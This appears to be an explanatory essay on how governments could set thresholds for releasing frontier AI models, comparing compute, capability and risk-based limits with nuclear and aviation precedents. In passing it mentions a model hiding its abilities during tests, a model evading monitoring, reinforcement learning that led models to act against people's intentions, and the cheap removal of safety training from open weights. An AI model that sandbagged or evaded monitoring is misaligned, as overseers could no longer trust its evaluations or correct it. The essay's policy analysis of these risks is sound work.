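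In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had never supported a ban on open weights, and he described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He did want mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. A high threshold based on dangerous abilities would be compatible with his position and would leave most open-weight models alone, so startups could still adapt them and researchers could still study them.

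A low threshold would be much harder to defend than a high one, because it could reserve ordinary commercial models for a few approved companies. Even a high threshold would give some power to whoever decides which defenders may use the models above it. The worry about concentrated power would be weaker if many competitors could meet the standard, outsiders could challenge refusals, and universities and small organisations got access as readily as large companies. If approvals went mostly to established companies and their customers, that would be good evidence that the critics were right.

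### Enforcement and surveillance

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would let companies keep selling their existing models and would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

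Hodak was talking about training, which a company can do in private. A public release is much easier to detect, so a regulator could enforce a threshold for general release by inspecting a handful of developers and fining those that broke the rules. Hodak's objection applies more to Bengio's proposal, which would require developers to show that a system is safe before they train it.

Open weights are harder to control because a government can punish a company for publishing them but cannot find every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, including stronger protection against theft, limits on open release and models that run only on particular hardware. It also suggests preventing people from training such models. Theft protection and release limits mostly affect developers, but hardware limits could affect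 anyone who buys a chip, and checking all training could mean monitoring people who have never released a model.

Toner explains why such controls would become more intrusive over time. Although the best models cost more and more to build, matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that once needed a giant data centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with enough soil. She thinks controlling enormous computing clusters is much more realistic than trying to find someone with eight chips in a basement.

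Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s as a warning. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and action by the executive branch eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. The episode shows that officials can underestimate the benefits of a technology they fear, though encryption could not plan a cyberattack or help somebody make a virus, which people fear AI models could do.

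Hodak's objection is strong against a permanent limit on abilities that many people can cheaply reproduce, but weak against a temporary limit on the few most expensive models. It would fail against a threshold that inspectors could enforce by checking large developers and data centres, without monitoring ordinary users. Hodak would have the better case if the rule soon required tracking personal computers, or if officials used their powers against political opponents.

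### Liability and insurance

Governments could also let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm their models cause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that some people expect existing liability law to play a key part in governing AI. Under negligence law, victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they would have to show only that the model caused the harm. Either way, officials would not need to decide in advance which models were dangerous, and developers would have a financial reason to act on what they know about their own models.

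Insurers would add a second judgement. An insurer that expected to pay for an accident could inspect a company's safeguards, charge more if they were poor, or refuse to cover a release. This should work fairly well for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. The largest AI companies could probably pay for $1 billion in damage from a cyberattack, the amount at which California begins to treat property damage as catastrophic.

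Liability works much less well when the harm exceeds what a company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and the release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not release the model. But this company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million and it still expects to gain $900 million from the release.

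Compulsory insurance reduces the problem but does not solve it. Insurers also pay only up to a limit, so a further $50 billion of cover would add only $50 million to the expected payment. Insurers may refuse to offer that much cover, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on and one event could produce claims against many of their customers at once. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, it would in practice ban release.

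Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial solution in which courts could award extra damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct had also risked a disaster too large for the company to pay for. The company would then pay for some of that risk while it still had money. This would work only if a smaller accident happened first and a court estimated the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Victims would also have to prove which model an attacker used, which could be difficult if the attacker had run an altered copy on a private computer.

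American nuclear operators carry insurance and also need a licence to run a reactor. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has provided for private insurance and limited the industry's liability for an accident. The industry now shares costs above each plant's own cover, up to a total of about $16 billion. Bengio similarly wants both insurance and approval for AI.

Liability is a good alternative to a low threshold, where companies can pay for most of the harm they might cause, but it is poorly suited to pandemics or other disasters that could kill very large numbers of people. It would work better for such disasters if insurers offered enough cover and refused it to developers with poor safeguards, though compensation still could not reverse the deaths.

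## Defining a threshold by computing power or capability

A government that wants to license frontier models, or require insurance for them, must first specify which models it means. It can set a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which the developer can calculate, or on what the model can do, which somebody has to test. Of the two, only a compute threshold can be applied before training begins, but it misses a small model with a dangerous skill, which a capability threshold would cover.

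### Counting operations

A compute rule can be very short. For example, anyone who uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the regulator and let it examine the model before release. Developers can estimate the number of operations with the formula

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts only the part in use.

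Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta published in 2024. Then

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A model with that many parameters would pass the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion.

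The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It can also try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

The American order required less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they would reduce hazards, and share the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither threshold would have prevented the release of the model in the example.

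### What a compute count misses

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the best evidence so far of how much a compute threshold can miss on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Even so, most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which starts at 10²⁶ operations.

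McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a model that used to take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations will take 6 × 10²⁵ and drop below California's threshold without becoming any less dangerous. The most efficient developers benefit first. Anthropic, which has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, expects the lower figure to affect it more than it affects most competitors because it thinks it trains models more efficiently.

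Companies have tried to correct for this by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. In the example, the 6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The correction makes sense inside a company, but using it in a law would give up much of the clarity that makes compute attractive. Someone would have to estimate how much each new method had helped, and the developer would have most of the data.

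The formula also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets rewards for solving them. A rule can include the operations from this stage, as California's does, but it still counts every operation equally. Training a model to attack computer networks may add far more dangerous skill than using the same number of operations to train it to predict web pages.

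People can also get more out of a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it work for longer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a user has it make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, using 100,000 tokens each, the total is 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about two millionths of the training compute, but it might let a model that usually fails succeed at least once.

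Distillation is a larger loophole. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. If the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, its training takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the figure for the model in the example. It won't gain all of the stronger model's skills, but it may gain the one that worried the regulator. A law could require the developer to count the stronger model's training compute as well, but that would work only if the developer admitted where the answers came from.

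Specialised models can be smaller still. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a model for finding medicines. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Nobody made the molecules, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a person could produce them. Biden's order partly allowed for such models by setting a much lower threshold of 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

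For these reasons many researchers would use compute only to choose which models to examine. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a large amount can put a model under stricter rules but a small amount should not excuse it from them. Mistakes also do less harm when the threshold only triggers testing. If a harmless model is tested unnecessarily, the developer loses some time and money, whereas a ban based on the same number would keep a useful product from everyone. A regulator can therefore set the threshold fairly low, as long as it has enough staff to test the models above the threshold and can call in smaller ones that look dangerous.

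### Building a biological threshold

After choosing a model to examine, the regulator needs to know which results would count as dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a standard specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Such a standard is hard to write. The biological threshold below follows the paper's advice, but the threshold and its numbers are invented.

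The threat is the deliberate release of a known disease-causing agent that could kill thousands of people. The actor is one person with an undergraduate degree in biology, an ordinary budget and no experience with weapons. The task is to make and use the agent with the model's help. Evaluators cannot test this directly, so they choose harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

Evaluators begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, because it is quick and cheap. If the model scores highly, experts question it in depth and the evaluators run a trial with volunteers. Everyone in the trial can use the internet and the scientific literature, but a randomly chosen half can also use the model, with its safeguards switched off. The evaluators judge the model mainly by the difference between the two groups' success rates.

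If officials decide that an increase of 30 percentage points would be intolerable, they might set the threshold at 15 to leave a safety margin. The evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do, and somebody may later find a better way to use it. The Berkeley recommendations suggest a similar margin for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, with a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

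The evaluators also need a rule for handling chance variation. If each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed with the internet alone while 18 succeed with the model, the measured increase is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. The measured increase is below the 15-point threshold but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the outcome depends on which one the rule uses. The Berkeley researchers allow either, but recommend a larger sample whenever the interval overlaps the threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 13, entirely below the threshold. That would require 800 volunteers, which is a lot to recruit for one model.

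A developer whose model crossed 15 points could not publish its weights, and could release the model generally only if independent testers had tried and failed to get past its safeguards. At 30 points, the developer would have to stop building and deploying the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes existing guidance from the US standards agency NIST that a developer whose system poses catastrophic risks should safely stop building and deploying it until those risks "can be sufficiently managed". NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a law would have to make the duty binding and specify who decides when the developer may resume.

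### Building a cyber threshold

For cyberattacks, the threat might be someone taking over the network of a hospital group or a power company. The actor is a small criminal gang with basic programming skills and $10,000 to spend on AI. The budget belongs in the definition because a gang with more money can let the model make more attempts. The gang's task is to gain control of the whole network, starting from one ordinary employee's account and without expert help.

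Outside specialists build ten simulated networks that run current software and have human defenders, and they keep the details secret. The model runs without safeguards and gets hacking tools and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. It attacks each network ten times within the budget. The evaluators count a network as beaten if any attempt succeeds, since real attackers can try again. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of beating a network at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Reporting its average success rate instead would make it look much safer.

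The model crosses the threshold if it beats three of the ten networks. Beating one sets off an alert, which serves as the safety margin. Google DeepMind used a similar alert in 2025 for its cyber threshold, which at the time covered models that could help cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off the alert that March. Google thought one of its next versions might reach the full threshold within months, so it began preparing its response early. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise wants a large gap between the abilities that staff must report and those that stop a project.

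After an alert, the developer in this example must inform the regulator within a week. If the model beats three networks, the developer may release it only to approved defenders until outside testers confirm that its filters work for the general public. The developer also may not publish the weights. If the model beats eight networks, the developer may not release it to anyone outside the company.

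A cyber threshold can change more often than a biological one. Software companies can fix a flaw in days or weeks, while stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes much longer. The Berkeley recommendations therefore suggest setting a firm limit for biological and similar weapons earlier than for cyberattacks. In the cyber example, the specialists could rebuild the ten networks every six months with the latest defences. A model that once crossed the threshold might then fall below it, and the regulator could allow a wider release.

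### How the Berkeley wording compares with OpenAI's

The two invented thresholds are much more detailed than any in the Berkeley paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the paper proposes a threshold at which a model is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" such as the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. A model could meet it by providing information or by helping to plan or carry out an attack. "Substantially" means more than an effect that researchers can barely detect, but the paper gives no number.

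OpenAI's High threshold for biology has the same problem, because "meaningful" help is no easier to measure than "substantial" help. The baselines are also similar, since the tools of 2021 were mostly search engines and written sources. The main difference is that OpenAI's threshold covers help to novices with known threats, so it would miss a model that is useless to a beginner but saves a trained virologist months of work on a known agent. Berkeley's wording would cover that model because it applies to anyone the model helps, so it is probably the better starting point for a law, although a regulator would still need to test the model with several kinds of people.

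The two differ much more on cyberattacks. OpenAI's Critical rating requires a model to work without human help, whereas Berkeley's threshold applies once a model has enough expertise to "assist in the creation of novel and/or highly sophisticated attacks". Mythos Preview would easily have crossed Berkeley's threshold, although it might not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical. A good coding assistant could also help a skilled hacker with part of a sophisticated attack, so Berkeley's wording, read literally, might cover most of the strong coding models on sale.

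Berkeley would also treat the threshold as crossed if a model changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could respond, or made attacks practical against targets that had previously escaped them. Both concerns are sensible, but a test of the model alone cannot show either one, and hospitals or water companies would report a new wave of attacks only after the model's release. Such signs are more useful for deciding when to tighten a threshold than for deciding on the first release.

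The Berkeley researchers wanted some thresholds only to require stronger protections, not to halt development or release. But they thought some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because in early 2025 people could get around almost all safeguards. Filters have since improved, so that reason is now weaker for models on a company's own computers, but it still holds for models with open weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing.

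### Several steps in one rule

Both hypothetical rules have more than one step because a yes-or-no rule would handle many models badly. A hospital's security team, for example, may need a model that is too dangerous for anonymous users. Toh and Jain base their proposal for tiered access on this point. Under their proposal, independent evaluation bodies would decide who may use each class of model.

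| Tier | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Anyone, including anonymous users | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3. Frontier | Approved organisations, for approved purposes, with records of their use | Not available for download |

A capability ceiling sits above the third tier, and nobody should build or deploy a model that exceeds it. As a release threshold, this scheme means general release for models in the first tier, limited release for those in the third, and no release for those above the ceiling.

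Toh and Jain would judge each model in four ways: by its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the fields in which people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. Each judgement produces a tier, and the highest one applies. They write this as

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

Suppose a company offers a tutoring model for schools. Its purpose and field put it in tier 1 and its capability in tier 2, but the whole model goes into tier 3 because it can work for days with authority to act on outside systems. A developer therefore cannot escape the rules by calling a powerful model educational. To judge capability, Toh and Jain would look at training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous skills, and would rely mainly on the tests for dangerous skills to separate tier 2 from tier 3.

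The proposal gives no test scores for the boundaries, so the evaluation bodies would have to set them, which is the hardest part of the work. It would also restrict many models besides the most dangerous ones. Many coding agents already work for long periods with authority to change files and run programs, which is enough to push them towards tier 3. The public would lose access to many products it now uses, even if filters had removed the skills that made them dangerous.

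A better version would assign the tier to a model together with its safeguards. Fable could then qualify for general release while Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, stayed limited to approved users. Evaluators would have to test both the underlying model and the filters. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the evaluators would ignore the filters and judge the model after trying to retrain it for harmful work.

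### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on neither compute nor tests of dangerous skills. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, did name a measure: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a text has n tokens and the model gave each correct token a probability pᵢ before seeing it. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

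L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Lower is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, L would be 0.69.

OpenAI published its own models' scores with the proposal. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that Pachocki thought transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics had begun to emerge below 0.8. He expected more such skills between about 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be. The best argument for using perplexity is that a fall in it can be a sign that a model may have new abilities nobody has looked for yet, whereas a capability threshold covers only the dangers somebody has thought to test for.

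Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools now used to read a model's written reasoning. Because the limits would apply to development, they would also cover models that a company never released. Pachocki did not choose a number for the first limit, and OpenAI employees soon told critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

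A common limit on loss per token would be difficult to choose because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and company B's splits it into 320 with an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but B's model has the lower loss per token and would reach the limit first. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Regulators could solve it by measuring loss per character on the same secret text.

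Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised a harder problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

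OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed little difference between the perplexity scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He still thought perplexity was a good candidate to be one of several measures, and he wanted every frontier developer to publish its scores.

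Kaplan also thought developers could cheat very easily by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Davidmanheim agreed that cheating would be easy, but considered perplexity harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Even an honest developer could keep pretraining below the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worried that this would make models more likely to act against people's intentions, since Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to recent incidents.

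He suggested also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. These additions would make the limits much more useful, but most of them require the kind of testing that using perplexity was supposed to make unnecessary. A regulator could reasonably treat a drop in perplexity, like a high compute count, as a reason to examine a model more closely, and base the release decision on tests of what the finished model can do.

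### Compute and capability compared

A law could use a compute threshold to select models for testing and a capability threshold to decide how developers may release them. The table compares the two.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High. Developers can estimate the number before training, although the law must say which stages of training count. | Low if the law uses words like "substantial". Much higher if it specifies the actor, task, test and score. |
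| Cost | Low. Developers already keep most of the records. | High, especially for trials with volunteers or realistic simulated networks. Tests also need regular updates. |
| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy, through distillation, more efficient training or more computation at the time of use. | Harder if the tests are secret and independent. A developer could still train for the test, and a model might hide its abilities. |
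| Closeness to actual harm | Distant. The number says little about what a model can do. | Closer, because the test measures a dangerous skill. It does not show how likely anyone is to use it. |

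## Defining a threshold by the risk of harm

A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a power company's network, but not how many people will try, how often they will succeed or how much damage they will do. A risk threshold is meant to cover all of this. Under such a threshold, the government forbids any release that would push the probability of a given harm above a set limit. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have worked with such probabilities for decades, but they have far better records of how reactors and aircraft fail than anyone has for AI.

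### What the limit must specify

A limit of 1% a year means little until the government defines the harm it applies to. According to Koessler and colleagues, the government would have to decide which harms count and over what period. A year suits company planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. The limit would probably have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their models globally. The government would also have to decide which causes of harm count. It might include attacks by a model's users but leave out job losses.

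The number of separate limits also affects the total risk a government accepts. American regulators once had three limits for rocket launches, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast, all set at 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers together, which left the total about the same. A government that set one limit for AI cyberattacks, then set the same limit separately for biological weapons and for escaped models, would accept three times the risk of the first limit alone.

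A government can apply the limit directly. The developer then estimates each model's risk before release and, if the estimate is too high, adds safeguards and estimates again. The government can also work backwards from the limit to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommended this in 2024 because risk estimates were so unreliable. Under either method, they wanted the estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

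They still saw good reasons to set a numerical risk limit. It lets a government treat a cyberattack and an epidemic consistently, by measuring the harm from both in deaths or dollars. It also fixes the acceptable risk in advance, so a company that has just finished an expensive model cannot decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It leaves developers free to find the cheapest safeguards that work. Companies that set capability thresholds without a risk limit focus more on whether a capability could cause a disaster than on how likely that is.

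### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals make ten attempts a year to shut down a national power grid, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A successful attack would do $10 billion in damage. The expected number of successes is

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. The government has set a limit of 0.02.

A developer finishes a model that would triple each attempt's chance of success to 0.3%. That would give 0.03 successes a year, so the developer may not release the model as it is. The developer adds filters and account checks that remove 80% of the increase, cutting it from 0.02 to 0.004. The total falls to 0.014, so the developer may now release the model.

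The same calculation works for other figures. If attackers make n attempts a year, each with a chance p of success, and the model multiplies that chance by m while safeguards remove a share s of the increase, the risk is

R = n × p × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − s)].

Working backwards from the limit gives a capability threshold. Without safeguards, R reaches 0.02 when m is 2, so evaluators would need to test whether the model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success. For a model that triples that chance, the safeguards must remove at least half of the increase. Nobody had set such a figure when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did report how often the model refused forbidden requests, but a refusal rate is not s, because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If the developer published the weights, s would fall close to zero and the model in the example would exceed the limit.

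The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which a developer can hardly check. The table shows how the result changes if the true number is 1 or 100 instead of the estimated 10.

| Attempts a year | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

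If criminals make 100 attempts a year, the risk with the safeguarded model is seven times the limit. Better safeguards could not bring the risk below the limit, because it was already five times the limit before the model existed. If criminals make only one attempt a year, the developer could have released the model without safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and which targets are weak. A model may also change the number of attempts. If this one encouraged twice as many people to try, the risk with safeguards would be 0.028, and the model would fail.

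### How nuclear regulators chose their numbers

American regulators had no method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor accident until 1975, when a government study traced how failures of individual parts could combine into a disaster. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in August 2025, describes how the agency then chose its numerical safety goals. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 put pressure on it to say how safe a reactor had to be. An advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980, and the Commission tested a revised set for two years from 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986.

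For people living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the time, regulators estimated an American's yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal limited the yearly risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident to about 5 in 10 million. Many in the industry thought 0.1% was too strict and wanted 1%.

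The Commission also uses a benchmark of one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Across 100 reactors, that would be one accident a century. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, but engineers can calculate its probability more easily than they can calculate deaths. The benchmark therefore serves much the same purpose as a capability threshold for AI.

Another stand-in for the health goals worked badly. The Commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, and its staff then tried to define "large". By 1993 they had found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they gave up. A capability threshold could likewise fail to match the risk limit it stands in for.

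The Commission does not use any of these numbers to decide whether a plant gets a licence. In 1990 it ruled that the uncertainties were still too great for its numerical objectives to serve "as licensing standards or requirements". It uses them instead to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether to order improvements at existing plants. Its staff later wrote in a paper for the Commission that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation" but influenced regulatory decisions.

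That has begun to change for new reactors. Under a licensing route called Part 53, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive measures of risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants themselves propose both the measures and the targets, as Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings* explains. Part 53 arrived roughly half a century after the first large risk study.

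### Aviation and British safety law

The aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk equally among them:

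(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is about 100 times higher. The binding American regulation requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable". The number comes from guidance the Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988. A manufacturer may propose another way to comply, but it needs the agency's approval before it can sell the aircraft.

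Even a strict numerical limit does not protect against a danger that the manufacturer has misclassified. Boeing did not rate an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore did not apply to that failure. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a hospital would notice an attack in time.

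British nuclear regulators set two limits on the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. They consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The duty to do what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1974 law and is binding, whereas the limits come from regulators' guidance. British officials chose the limits partly by looking at risks that people already accept, such as driving.

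Critics find this middle band vague and think it encourages too much caution. In July 2026 the American nuclear regulator proposed removing a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported.

Many regulators have settled on 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual, often by copying one another, but they agree much less about disasters. One comparison cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. An AI regulator could therefore cite existing practice to justify thresholds that differ by a factor of 100,000.

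These precedents also exclude deliberate harm, the danger that worries AI regulators most. The American nuclear goals exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because "there is no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The aviation standard covers equipment failures but not bombs or hijackings. Parts wear out at fairly steady rates, while attackers choose the weakest target and change their methods when a defence works. A limit on the risk of AI misuse would require regulators to quantify this behaviour.

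### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In the example, the risk without the model was 0.01, and it would have been 0.1 if criminals made 100 attempts. A developer can fairly object that it did not create that risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a limit should usually apply to marginal risk, the risk the release adds, when AI worsens an existing danger. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

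Suppose the government lets each release add 0.005 successful attacks a year. The first model raises the total from 0.01 to 0.015, the second to 0.02, the third to 0.025 and the fourth to 0.03. Every model passes, yet the risk has tripled and exceeds the 0.02 that the government accepted in the earlier example. This can happen whenever each developer measures the added risk from the level after the previous release. If the fourth developer had to measure it from a fixed year before any of the four models appeared, it would find an increase of 0.02, which is above the 0.005 limit.

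Companies compare their models with different baselines. In April 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues reviewed current practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found four: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected, and think comparisons with competitors may make it worse. Two companies using different baselines can also report very different marginal risks for equally dangerous models.

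Other industries use relative standards without this problem. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. If every new system meets that standard, a series of approvals cannot raise the risk. An AI rule that allows a small increase each time could let those increases add up.

Adding the increases together in this example may overstate the danger. If four models teach the same skill, a criminal who already uses one gains little from the other three, and the total might stay near 0.015. The increases add up when the models help different people, are good at different parts of an attack, or keep getting stronger. A regulator would have to estimate the overlap itself, because a developer has an incentive to claim that its model adds nothing new.

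A government could avoid the problem by capping the total risk. In the example, a cap of 0.02 leaves room for an increase of 0.01, which two releases would use up. The government would then have to decide which developers could use that room. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies that hurry, while an auction would favour the richest. The government could also require earlier developers to improve their safeguards before anyone released another model. That would be fairer to newcomers but would not work for models whose weights had already been published.

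### Weighing the benefits

A limit of zero risk would block many useful models, so a government has to consider benefits at some point. Koessler and colleagues would have it consider them when setting the limit, and accept more risk from a more valuable technology. A developer whose model exceeded the limit could not then justify releasing it by arguing that it was unusually useful. Drug regulators, by contrast, weigh the benefits of each product.

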